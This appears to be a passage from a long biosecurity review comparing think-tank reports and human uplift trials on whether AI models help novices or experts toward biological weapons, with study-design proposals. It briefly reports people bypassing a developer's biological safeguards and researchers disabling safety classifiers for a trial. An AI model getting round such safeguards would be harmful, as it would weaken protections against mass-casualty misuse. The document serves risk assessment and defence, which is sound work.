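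The table shows why uplift in one group does not translate directly into overall risk. Among people with bachelor's degrees, the share who could make a virus rises elevenfold and the share who would try doubles, so the risk from this group rises 22-fold. The overall probability rises only about sevenfold, partly because biologists with PhDs account for much of the initial risk and their success rate only doubles. A trial of novices provides no information about these biologists.

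Righetti's higher figure is conditional, so it is not an estimate of the current risk. Hong and colleagues' trial did not meet his laboratory condition of a 10 percentage point gain, since the upper end of its 95% interval was 6.9 points, though later AI models may produce a larger gain. The attempt rates are the weakest part of his model, because no trial can measure them and there have been very few attacks.

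### What the think-tank reviews add

Few think-tank reviews set out their premises this explicitly. They also rely heavily on each other's sources, so the table below separates what each one contributes. The RAND entry is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). The others are *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* from Harvard's Belfer Center, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The commission is a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, and its document updates the Apollo Program for Biodefense, the commission's list of technology priorities.

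| Review | What it adds | What it takes from others |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, August 2024 | An account of two camps of experts and four capabilities to watch | Early studies by OpenAI, RAND and Anthropic, and the classroom exercise |
| CSIS, August 2025 | An interview with a biosecurity expert | Developers' tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, the National Academies report, and Peppin and colleagues' review |
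| Brent and McKelvey, December 2025 | Conversations with three models from 2024 and a case study of a bomb-maker | Past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026 | A policy priority, with no new test | A study of DNA screening and the Virology Capabilities Test |
| Belfer Center, 2026 | Its own risk scores | Published research, including tests of virology knowledge |

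The CNAS report is now mainly of historical interest. It called AI's effect on biological risk so far "marginal" and said that people often underestimated the other hurdles. Among the experts it described, the less worried stressed how hard it is to make, store and spread a weapon, while the more worried pointed to experiments in which scientists had built viruses from purchased materials. The report recommended that governments watch four capabilities, including models' ability to give laboratory instructions and automated laboratories' ability to replace skilled workers.

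CSIS put more weight on how quickly assessments were changing. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both become more concerned since Peppin and colleagues cited their reassuring results. This is a good reason not to rely on old tests. But CSIS wrote that the companies were now flagging "substantial and immediate" risks, whereas OpenAI had said only that it expected to cross its threshold in the near future. CSIS also highlighted an Anthropic employee who scored 91 per cent in a planning trial with a threshold of 80 per cent, though it acknowledged that the average score was below the threshold. One person's high score doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show how that person would have done without AI.

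CSIS argued that the barriers were already falling by comparing the roughly 4,500 people in the US wartime weapons programme with the fewer than two dozen technical members of Aum Shinrikyo, and then with two scientists who recreated an extinct virus in 2017 for about $100,000. But the wartime programme was meant to produce weapons, whereas the two scientists, who were already experts, made only a virus. The trend therefore supports the claim that making biological material has become cheaper more strongly than the claim that an untrained person could complete an attack.

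The Apollo update, from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, makes the strongest claim about trials and gives the least support for it. It states, without citing a source, that controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific backgrounds write much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they have AI. When it later calls for trials with meaningful baselines, it cites the paper on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is a benchmark rather than a trial. It also says that "that gap closed" over successive models. If the gap is the difference between people with and without AI, its closing would mean that uplift had disappeared, which is presumably not what the commission meant.

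The commission also defines uplift as an increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm. A trial of written plans does not measure that ability, so calling its results uplift assumes what a reviewer needs to examine. The update does not mention Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which had appeared five months earlier. Many of the update's recommendations, such as better disease surveillance, would be useful against natural outbreaks even if AI uplift turned out small.

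CSIS and the commission both doubt that DNA screening will remain effective, but they appear to rely on the same research, which found that some screening software missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. CSIS, unlike the commission, also reported that the researchers then updated the software and raised detection to as much as 97 per cent. The research shows that screening can fail and be repaired, but not how often a real attacker would get through, especially since the attacker would also need a design that worked.

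The Belfer Center combined its premises into scores from 1 to 5. It gave a natural outbreak under current conditions a 2 and AI-enabled threats over the next two years a 3, rising to 4 over two to five years or more without further safeguards. The difference between 2 and 3 does not measure AI's effect, because the lower score is for natural disease and the higher one is for misuse. The Belfer Center also gave the AI scenarios a "medium" likelihood, which it defined as 10 to 40 per cent, but it showed no calculation. With better safeguards, it lowered the long-term score to 3 because it expected less impact, but it kept the likelihood at medium. Yet it attributed the improvement partly to tighter control of biological materials, which should also make an attack less likely.

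### Can laboratory know-how be put into words?

People were arguing about tacit knowledge long before chatbots. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes an earlier prediction that synthetic biology would remove the need for such knowledge, and *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* listed these "de-skilling" claims among the field's myths. Ouagrham-Gormley traces similar warnings back to the 1980s. The poor record of these warnings is a reason for caution about similar claims for AI, but chatbots can answer a beginner's questions, which earlier technologies could not do.

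Brent and McKelvey argue that many safety assessments wrongly treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on their paper, they propose dividing it into separate capabilities, many of which a model could then describe. Their proposal is convincing for the small, unrecorded adjustments that Sandbrink called "weak" tacit knowledge. However, under their definition, anything a model can describe is no longer tacit. So even if a model can describe a great deal, the knowledge it can't describe may still be important.

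Sceptics say the rest is essential. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera stresses muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn by working with a mentor. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some personal skill is unconscious, so an experienced scientist may not know what to pass on. Other knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. But not every manual skill is a serious obstacle. The Belfer Center cites the use of a micropipette as an example of tacit knowledge, yet about four in five novices in Hong and colleagues' study passed the warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid, with or without AI.

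Brent and McKelvey reported that three language models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on producing a live virus from purchased DNA. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because a conversation doesn't test whether a novice could carry out the advice, and turning a virus into a weapon takes further steps. Chan and colleagues described these 2024 models as "current" in September 2026.

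Ouagrham-Gormley replies that AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert would not recognise. Anthropic's 2026 trial gives this some support, since even biologists using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per plan. More accurate models would weaken this objection but not the one about unconscious skill, at least while the help consists of words and images.

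Brent and McKelvey's remaining premise is that a determined person can turn written guidance into physical results. Their main example is the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 after learning from the internet, without scientific training. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. The case shows that a lone novice can complete a difficult technical project, including the troubleshooting. But he worked with chemicals, not living material, and his is a single case, chosen because he succeeded. He also had no chatbot. If the internet was already enough, the case suggests that novices can achieve a lot without AI, and it provides little evidence about what AI adds.

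Ouagrham-Gormley's main counterexample is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it until the designers came to work alongside them. Reaching production took five years, much of it spent adapting the process to the site. This is strong evidence that written instructions were not enough, even for trained staff. However, the factory was working on an industrial scale, which a small group might not need. The visiting designers could also answer questions, unlike the written instructions, and nobody knows how much of their help a language model could replace.

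The dispute therefore depends on why people fail, which success rates alone do not show. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends that future trials focus more on the mechanisms of uplift than on statistical significance. Better models should help if novices fail mainly because they lack information, but better written advice may change little if they fail because they cannot perform a technique or recognise a bad result. For now, Hong and colleagues' trial counts against the strongest version of Brent and McKelvey's argument, because participants with newer models still did not complete the core tasks more often than the comparison group.

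### Laboratories and materials

Even a skilled person needs a laboratory. Ho and Berg report virologists' objection that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention, and the reply that many people already have access to one. The Belfer Center says the physical barriers are weakening but accepts that, as of 2026, developing a weapon still depends on laboratories, equipment and trained staff. CNAS noted that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, could supply some of the missing skill and equipment. Most, but not all, of these laboratories screen orders.

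Laboratory access and skill usually go together, which makes it harder to judge risk from trial results. Novices may gain the most knowledge from AI, but they seldom have a laboratory. Specialists have both the laboratory and the skill, so they may need little help. The Belfer Center gives the example of Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher and the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. AI may make the most practical difference to people in between, such as scientists from neighbouring fields who have equipment but lack a particular expertise.

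Equipment can also affect how much skill a person needs. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force secret programmes to buy from many sources, which leaves them with parts that may not work together. The programmes then have to do more research, which exposes gaps in what they know. A reviewer who estimates access and skill separately and multiplies the two could miss this effect.

### The burden of proof

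The same evidence can support both the conclusion that AI has not been shown to increase the risk and the conclusion that AI has not been ruled out as a risk. For example, Hong and colleagues' modelled estimate for a typical laboratory task is compatible with both no effect and a doubling, so the trial neither showed uplift nor ruled out substantial uplift.

Reviewers choose between these statements partly by deciding which side has to prove its case. Peppin and colleagues put the burden on people who claim that AI is dangerous. CSIS rejected that approach, arguing that a security policy cannot consider only the kinds of attack that have already happened. Anthropic put the burden on showing that a model is safe when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had warned that rapid gains on benchmarks were making large-scale risks harder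 to rule out.

Either burden can be impossible to meet. Nobody can run a trial of a real attack, and the January 2025 report noted that secrecy and legal limits on testing keep much of the relevant evidence out of reach. Proving safety is no easier. If nobody in a trial of *n* people succeeds, the true success rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about:

3 ÷ n

With 77 people, the limit is about 4 per cent. To reduce it to 0.1 per cent, 3,000 people would all have to fail. Even 0.1 per cent of Righetti's figure of 20 million people with STEM bachelor's degrees is 20,000 people.

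The evidence required for a measure should depend on the measure proposed. Righetti estimated the harm in his main AI scenario at about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion. Even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that AI had reached that level, the expected loss would be about $1 billion a year. On those figures, a safeguard that cost $100 million a year and prevented most of the harm would be worthwhile, but a measure costing $50 billion would not. CSIS's case against waiting is therefore strongest for cheap restrictions, while Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that rules based on worst cases can obstruct useful research carries more weight as restrictions become more expensive.

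## Comparing the reviews' conclusions

Some of the reviews seem to contradict each other. Peppin and colleagues found no immediate risk from AI, while Brent and McKelvey concluded that it already increases the risk of biological weapons. They may have been answering different questions, in which case both could be right.

### How to match two reviews

A reader can start by rewriting each conclusion to specify the AI system, the user, the outcome, the date of the newest evidence and the standard of proof. For language models, Peppin and colleagues' "no immediate risk" becomes something like "trials of models released by early 2024 did not show that people plan attacks significantly better with AI than with the internet alone". Someone worried about newer models could accept this much narrower claim.

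The reader can then compare the two sentences item by item. If the systems, users or outcomes differ, both conclusions may be true. The relevant date is that of the newest model or study the reviewer relied on, because a review can appear long after its evidence. If only the date differs, the older review may have been right when it was written. If only the standard of proof differs, the reviewers may accept the same facts but disagree about what to do while the evidence is uncertain.

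The reader can test how much an item matters by imagining it were different in one review and asking whether the verdict would change. Any disagreement left after matching all five items is about how to interpret the evidence.

The table compares the main reviews on these items. Few reviewers state their standard of proof, so most entries in that column are inferred from how they argue. The table omits Sandbrink's review because it predates the trials, and the Global Risk Index because it rates tools and does not judge uplift.

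| Review | AI system | User | Outcome | Newest evidence | Standard of proof | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Language models, automated laboratories | Attackers in general | Biological attack | Trials from early 2024 | Expert judgement | Marginal effect so far |
| Peppin and colleagues | Language models, biological AI tools | Attackers in general | Planning an attack or making an agent | Trials of models from early 2024 | Danger must be shown | No immediate risk |
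| National Academies | Biological AI tools | Not specified | Design of toxins and viruses | Late 2024 | Capability must be shown | Toxins yes, new pandemic viruses no |
| Ho and Berg | Language models | Amateurs | Developing a weapon | Developers' tests, mid-2025 | Danger must be shown, but doubt justifies precaution | Danger unproven, safeguards justified |
| CSIS | Mainly language models | Terrorists | Biological attack | Developers' tests, mid-2025 | Act before an attack proves the danger | Barriers are falling |
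| Brent and McKelvey | Three language models | Motivated users, including novices | Accurate guidance on making a virus | Models from 2024 | A demonstration is enough | Risk has already increased |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose AI, including some biological models | Novices and experts | Help with weapons development | November 2025 | Report the evidence and its uncertainty | More help than the internet, unclear effect on risk |
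| NTI | Language models, biological AI tools | Varied | Future capabilities | Interviews to April 2026 | Expert judgement | Mixed evidence, steady progress expected |
| May 2026 literature review | Mainly language models | Novices to experts | Performance in trials | Trials published by May 2026 | Comparison with a control group | Uplift exists, but no credible attack yet |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Language models | People with modest scientific training | Quality of attack plans | Cites no trial | Not stated | Much better plans with AI |
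| Belfer Center | AI-enabled biotechnology | Novices to insiders | Likelihood and impact of misuse | 2026 | Authors' own scores | Risk will rise without more safeguards |
| Chan and colleagues | Language models, biological AI tools | Novices to experts | Steps from information to release | 2026, with some models from 2024 | Authors' judgement | Partly trained people may gain most |
| Congressional Research Service | AI in biology generally | Individuals | Knowledge or skills | November 2026 policy, no trial | Not stated | Undecided |

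### Peppin and colleagues against Brent and McKelvey

The reviews' dates explain little of the difference between their conclusions. Peppin and colleagues first published their review in December 2024, a year before RAND published the final version of Brent and McKelvey's. But Brent and McKelvey had posted a draft in June 2025, the same month that Peppin and colleagues' final version appeared. The newest model in Peppin and colleagues' table of studies was Claude 3, from 2024, and Brent and McKelvey put questions to three other models from that year.

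The two reviews' conclusions may have covered the same models. Peppin and colleagues applied their verdict to "current, publicly available" language models, which by December 2024 included those that Brent and McKelvey queried. None of the trials in Peppin and colleagues' table had tested those models, so applying the verdict to them was an extrapolation.

The reviews examined very different outcomes. Peppin and colleagues asked whether people did better with AI than with the internet, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model's guidance was accurate. Both findings can be true, because a model can give accurate guidance that a determined person could also have found online.

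Changing the premise about tacit knowledge affects the two conclusions differently. If Brent and McKelvey are right that models can put the necessary know-how into words, Peppin and colleagues would lose one reason for thinking that better information would not lead to an attack. They would still have their point about access to equipment and materials, and the trials that found no significant uplift, which involved written plans and needed no laboratory skill.

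If hands-on skill is essential and cannot be put into words, Brent and McKelvey's finding about accurate guidance would still hold, but they could no longer conclude that models can guide motivated users all the way to a weapon. Their conclusion therefore depends more on how much tacit knowledge matters than Peppin and colleagues' does. The most relevant evidence on this point is Hong and colleagues' trial, which did not show that AI helps novices complete the laboratory work.

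The remaining difference is about the standard of proof. Peppin and colleagues consider the existing tests inadequate and conclude that the concern about AI lacks support. Brent and McKelvey also consider the tests inadequate, but they conclude that the reassurances about AI lack support.

RAND has published on both sides of this dispute. The abstract of its 2024 trial says that language models "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack, while Brent and McKelvey's title says that models increase it. This does not mean that RAND changed its position, because the two publications have different authors and the trial compared scores for written plans, which do not measure risk. It is therefore better to compare individual publications than the organisations that issued them.

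### The National Academies against the International AI Safety Report

The National Academies committee sounds more reassuring than Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mostly because the committee excluded chatbots from its review. That exclusion is the only reason it has no finding to compare with the report's claim that AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone.

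But the two scopes overlap. Bengio and colleagues count a biological AI tool as general-purpose if people can adapt it to many tasks, and they list AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as examples. The two reviews can therefore disagree about such tools, and matching them shows where they do:

| Question about biological AI tools | National Academies, March 2025 | International Report, February 2026 | Explanation |
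|---|---|---|---|
| Can they redesign toxins? | Yes | Yes | No disagreement |
| Can they design a virus? | No available tool can | One model has, for a virus that infects bacteria | Newer evidence |
| Can chatbots operate them? | A future possibility | AI agents already can | Newer evidence |
| Can they make pathogens more harmful? | They may model a few relevant features | Some can generate designs more harmful than natural equivalents | Partly unresolved |
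| Do the designs still need testing? | Yes | Yes, and many fail | No disagreement |

Bengio and colleagues make a stronger claim about more harmful pathogens than the committee does, but they give it only one sentence and one reference, and they do not say whether anyone made or tested the designs. A reviewer would need to read the underlying study before treating the claim as evidence of progress since 2025.

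Once scope and date are accounted for, this is the only disagreement left.

### Where the reviews agree

Most of the reviews that cover language models support the claim that the evidence of models' knowledge is stronger than the evidence that they help people apply it. Bengio and colleagues place the main gap in the evidence between demonstrated capabilities and estimates of risk. Ho and Berg and the May 2026 reviewer reached similar conclusions from developers' tests and from human trials. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the two trials published that February, suggests that AI is removing intellectual obstacles faster than physical ones. Brent and McKelvey are the clearest exception, because they treat accurate guidance as sufficient evidence that a model can help. The National Academies committee cannot be placed on either side.

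The reviews also broadly agree that physical work remains a barrier. The National Academies committee called production a significant bottleneck, and Peppin and colleagues described "formidable barriers" of equipment, materials and laboratory skill. CNAS, the Belfer Center and the Congressional Research Service also consider physical work an obstacle, though the Belfer Center thinks it is weakening. Bengio and colleagues, however, say it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back.

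This agreement hides a large difference over how many people can already get past the barrier. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti's 2025 model, which the previous section described, implies a much larger number who could make a virus in a laboratory before AI improves further:

(150,000 × 20%) + (20 million × 1%) + (200 million × 0.1%) = 430,000

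The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Peppin and colleagues' figure also accounts for materials. Still, a reviewer who writes only that "physical barriers remain" could mean barriers that only 30,000 people can pass or barriers that more than 400,000 can.

The agreement also depends on the assumption that attackers do their own laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a case in which a novice uses AI to write a protocol and trained staff or a cloud laboratory carry it out. This would remove most of the difficulties that novices had in Hong and colleagues' trial, but the novice would have to get the order past the laboratory's checks.

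The third point, that public evidence is thin, has the widest support. Reviewers on both sides make it, including Peppin and colleagues, Brent and McKelvey, Ho and Berg, and Bengio and colleagues. The National Academies committee found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of biological AI tools. The reviews by the committee, Peppin and colleagues, and Bengio and colleagues all predate the 2026 trials, so a reviewer who repeats any of these statements today should say what has been published since.

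### Counting studies instead of reviews

When several reviews agree, they may only be repeating the same few studies. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, reports that "as of late 2024" AI did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons beyond existing information sources. It cites RAND's trial, Peppin and colleagues' review and a US commission on biotechnology.

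The three sources overlap because Peppin and colleagues' review includes RAND's trial and quotes the commission. Counting all three separately would count the trial and the commission twice. Peppin and colleagues date the commission's conclusion to January 2024, eleven months before their review appeared, so the commission could not have relied on the review or on any evidence from late 2024.

CNAS, Peppin and colleagues and the May 2026 reviewer all used the 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI, and CSIS cited Peppin and colleagues. Reports of low uplift in all four therefore come from the same two trials of old models, and one contractor was involved in both trials.

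The more worried reviews also share sources. CSIS, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, and Bengio and colleagues all cite the Virology Capabilities Test, so any flaw in that test would affect all three.

To avoid counting the same study twice, a reviewer can list the original studies behind each conclusion, remove the duplicates, and count the separate teams that ran the remaining studies. However many reviews repeat the claim that AI gives novices little help in a laboratory, it is based on one large trial and a few small ones.

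A later review does not necessarily contain new evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference published in November 2026, draws on existing evaluations, incident records and expert assessments for its risk analysis. Its contributors also include Ya-Qin Zhang, a senior adviser to the International Report. If the two reports agree on a point, the reader needs to check whether the later one had any new evidence for it.

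### Where the reviews disagree

Reviewers disagree about whether AI will make novices or experts more dangerous first. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* said AI was lowering some barriers for both. The 2026 edition leaves open which group AI helps more. Chan and colleagues think people with partial training may gain most, while the May 2026 reviewer expects experts to reach a dangerous level first.

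Part of this dispute comes from assuming that the group that gains most from AI will also be the first to become dangerous, when these may be different groups. For example, a novice whose chance of success rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent has gained tenfold, but is still far less likely to succeed than an expert whose chance rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The rest of the dispute is substantive, and remains unresolved because no wet-lab trial has tested experts.

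The reviews also disagree about how much weight to give benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and treat it as evidence that models can supply some tacit knowledge. Peppin and colleagues give such tests less weight, as does NTI's Teran.

Some invented numbers show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could substantially help novices in a laboratory, and that a model with this ability would have a 95 per cent chance of passing a virology benchmark. If a model without the ability would still have a 60 per cent chance of passing, a pass raises the reviewer's estimate only slightly:

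(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 28%

If a model without the ability would have only a 10 per cent chance of passing, the same result raises the estimate to about 70 per cent. So two reviewers can start with the same estimate, see the same result and reach very different conclusions. They would agree much more closely after a failure, because it would lower the estimate to about 3 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second. Reviewers could make progress by stating how often they would expect a model without the ability to pass.

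The reviews also disagree about tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey say that safety assessments give it too much weight, while Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, says that assessments often give it too little. They may mean different assessments, so a reviewer should name the assessment before repeating either criticism.

### Who has changed their mind

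No one who wrote a major review appears to have publicly reversed their verdict since the start of 2025, though some may have done so in talks or interviews. Several have revised the text of their reviews.

In the first version of their paper, Peppin and colleagues quoted OpenAI's statement that its o1 models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats". In the final version, they replaced that passage with one about newer systems, citing OpenAI's finding that its deep research system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. They acknowledged that these systems had raised questions about whether models were approaching their developers' risk limits, but they kept their verdict, partly because Anthropic had cautioned that good results on expert-level tests might not carry over to the real world.

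Brent and McKelvey also kept their verdict but changed how they described the remedy. In their draft's abstract, they called for better benchmarks and warned that the window for using them "may have already closed". RAND's summary of the final version says instead that better benchmarks might reduce the risk but that broader measures may still be needed.

An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing included the remark "I'm not seeing chatbots coming up with a brand-new idea." The November 2026 edition omits it and says only that some people have downplayed what AI can currently do in biology. It gives no reason for the change, so the edit is weak evidence that its authors have become more concerned.

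Two University of Virginia commentaries differ in a way that fits the new trial evidence. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift*, from early February 2026, says models have moved from providing information to providing hands-on knowledge that once took years in a laboratory to acquire. *From Protocol to Pipette*, published five weeks later and after Hong and colleagues' trial results, treats the participants' preference for YouTube as a sign that people still learn physical skills better from demonstrations than from text.

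OpenAI changed its position most clearly. It had been reassuring about o1 in 2024, but according to Bengio and colleagues, in 2025 it began treating ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as "High capability" and turned on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it lacked "definitive evidence", so the decision was not a new finding that novices can make biological weapons with AI.

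## Naming the missing studies and keeping a review current

Reviewers disagree on several questions that the existing evidence cannot settle, such as whether AI will make novices or experts dangerous first. A reviewer can help by describing a study that could settle one of these questions, including its participants, comparison, outcome and main obstacle. A funder can act on that description more easily than on a general call for more research.

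The table lists seven gaps. Its last column includes some people who run trials, because they are often more specific than the reviewers. For example, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* proposes extending its trial methods to PhD students, chemical synthesis and biological AI tools.

| Missing study | Participants and comparison | Outcome | Main obstacle | Who names the gap |
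|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people in a wet lab | Biologists outside their speciality, with and without AI | Time and success on an unfamiliar method | Experts are scarce and differ widely in skill | May 2026 literature review, METR, Active Site |
| Larger novice trial with current models | About 320 novices per group, with and without AI | Completion of core tasks and of each step | Skilled staff, cost and changing models | Bengio and colleagues, May 2026 literature review, METR, Active Site |
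| Language models combined with biological AI tools | Life scientists new to the tools, with an AI agent or with manuals and the internet | A harmless design that works in a laboratory | Model refusals and the cost of testing designs | Lee and colleagues, Active Site; National Academies for the tools alone |
| End-to-end tasks | Small teams, with and without AI | A harmless product taken from design to final testing | Few teams would finish | Peppin and colleagues |
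| Chemical risks | Novices and chemists, with and without AI | A harmless compound that takes comparable skill to make | Separate equipment, safety rules and specialists | Active Site; in part, the reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Open-weight models | Novices with a downloadable model, a closed model or the internet alone | The same laboratory tasks | Deciding how far to adapt the model | May 2026 literature review |
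| Real misuse attempts | Known cases, compared with what the person could have done without AI | Stage reached, and whether AI made a difference | Secrecy, few cases and uncertain intent | January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* |

Detecting a doubling of the low completion rate in Hong and colleagues' trial would take 320 novices per group. At that trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant, 640 people would cost about $8 million, but the actual cost should be lower because, according to METR, most of the costs are fixed.

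The novice trial funded through the Frontier Model Forum appears to be the same one Active Site ran with Hong and colleagues, so it does not fill this gap. The Forum, an industry body, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, were funding a large wet-lab study of novices. Active Site thanks both organisations for supporting its trial, and the designs match. A reviewer who found the announcement and the paper separately could count one trial twice. No wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public yet.

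Organisers of an end-to-end study need a way to learn something even if almost nobody finishes. They could have some teams attempt the whole sequence and others attempt a single stage, starting from a harmless product they are given. Suppose half the teams succeed at the first stage, 40 per cent at the second and half at the third. Multiplying those rates predicts that 10 per cent would finish the whole sequence. If only 4 per cent do, that suggests teams have trouble joining the stages together, which separate trials of each stage would miss.

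Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers on closed models, so their results are a rough guide to an open-weight model of similar ability. However, someone could also train an open-weight model further on biological data. Organisers testing this would have to decide how much computing power, data and expertise an attacker might have, and the result would depend heavily on their choice.

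The main evidence on chemical risks comes from written plans. Gupta and colleagues had 137 people in their chemical groups and did not confirm material uplift. But experts rated the model's instructions as at least expert-level in 69 per cent of AI-assisted chemical plans, compared with 19 per cent of biological ones. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that findings about biology also apply to chemistry.

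Data on real misuse would be the most direct evidence, but they can be hard to interpret. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed its models' biological safeguards. Anthropic described these people as "working scientists" and did not claim they intended harm. A company's usage records show what people asked for, but seldom why they asked or what they did next. Developers, DNA suppliers and investigators could each hold part of the evidence on a case, so a trusted body would need to combine their records.

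### Comparing experts with themselves

Experts are harder to compare than novices because a recent graduate and a laboratory head may both count as experts. In a small trial, one group could do better because it happened to include more skilled people. A crossover design reduces this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Everyone does one task with the internet alone and a similar task with both the internet and AI. Half start with AI and half without it, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally.

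A crossover trial also needs fewer people. If *r* is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, and scores vary equally in both conditions, then:

people needed in a crossover trial = people needed in an ordinary trial × (1 − r) ÷ 2

With a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial would need 20 people to match an ordinary trial of 100. The formula applies to scores and completion times, which may suit experts better than success rates because many experts would succeed with or without AI. Completion times can also show effects that success rates don't. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

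The weakness of the design is carry-over, which happens when the first condition affects performance in the second. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body. But an expert who learns a technique from AI will still know it in the later task without AI. Let *u* be the true gain from AI, *p* the gain from practice, and *c* the knowledge carried over. The measured difference between working with AI and without it is:

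- u + p for people who start without AI
- u − p − c for people who start with AI
- u − c/2 on average

Practice effects cancel out, but carry-over shrinks the measured benefit of AI. If AI adds 10 points and people carry over 6 points of benefit, the trial will measure a gain of only 7. Using tasks that share fewer techniques would reduce carry-over but make it harder to match the tasks' difficulty.

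Having everyone work without AI first avoids carry-over from AI, but it mixes the effect of practice into the result. The two-day comparison by Gupta and colleagues has this problem. Giving AI to only half the participants for the second task fixes it. The AI group then improves by *u + p* and the other group by *p*, so the difference between them is *u*. With the same correlation of 0.6, and an analysis that adjusts for first-task scores, this design would need about 64 people instead of 100. That is more than a crossover trial would need, but the estimate would be much easier to trust.

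### Agents that use biological AI tools

Lee and colleagues at RAND tested whether AI agents can choose and operate biological AI tools. In the first part, seven models answered 61 questions about which tool to use, each in both multiple-choice and open formats. Many scored around 80 per cent when the question described a function, such as designing a protein, but all scored lower when it described a practical goal that carried some risk.

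Refusals explain only part of the drop, because models that answered nearly every question also did worse on the practical goals. But the two sets contained different questions, so some of the drop may come from that difference rather than from adding a goal.

In the second part, the agents operated two tools, one that predicts how viruses might escape immunity and one that designs proteins. They had to navigate the software, prepare the data and run the right code. The agents could do these tasks, but most did not succeed every time, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working independently. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues concluded that even a knowledgeable user may struggle to predict which information an agent needs.

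The researchers wrote that their questions about practical goals measure the "marginal uplift" agents may provide in choosing tools. However, the test had no human participants and no baseline, so it did not measure uplift. The researchers scored the agents' workflow but did not check whether any protein design would work.

The person in their threat model has a life-science background but no experience with these tools. An uplift trial could recruit such people and give one group an AI agent and the other group the tools' manuals and internet access. Researchers could then make the harmless proteins that participants designed and test whether they work. The AI agent should also attempt the task alone.

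### Practical difficulties in human trials

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. The RAND-led team discussed 16 studies with them, including six on biology, and the median study had 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, although the team had approached others, so the findings provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

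The interviews produced nine difficulties. The table pairs each with a possible response and an example from Hong and colleagues' trial.

| Difficulty | Possible response | Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some routes to harm | Build shared libraries of tasks | Five tasks along one route |
| AI is becoming part of everyday tools | Agree standard baselines | Internet, with AI blocked |
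| The people of most interest are hard to recruit | State how participants differ from them | 81% were undergraduates |
| Skill with AI varies and improves | Train participants and record their skill | Four hours of training |
| The model changes during the trial | Keep a fixed version available | Two models added near the end |
| The comparison group uses AI | Control devices and let people admit it without penalty | 4 of 76 reported occasional use |
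| Participants know they have AI | Hide group membership from assessors | Assessors did not know the groups |
| Secrecy hides methods and results | Agree publication rights in advance | Public paper with detailed methods |
| Results may not apply to later models | Repeat the same tasks | No repeat published yet |

Paskov and colleagues considered only one of these difficulties truly specific to language models, that the model can change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests even though its name had stayed the same. In a trial lasting months, participants could therefore use different systems without the researchers knowing.

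Hong and colleagues deliberately added new models during the trial. According to Active Site, participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. They could use GPT-5 for at most 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for at most five, so the trial provides little evidence about either model.

Participants' expectations can also affect how hard they try or how much they trust an answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI became less convinced between weeks 2 and 8 that it was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Hiding group membership from the assessors prevents biased marking but not these effects on participants.

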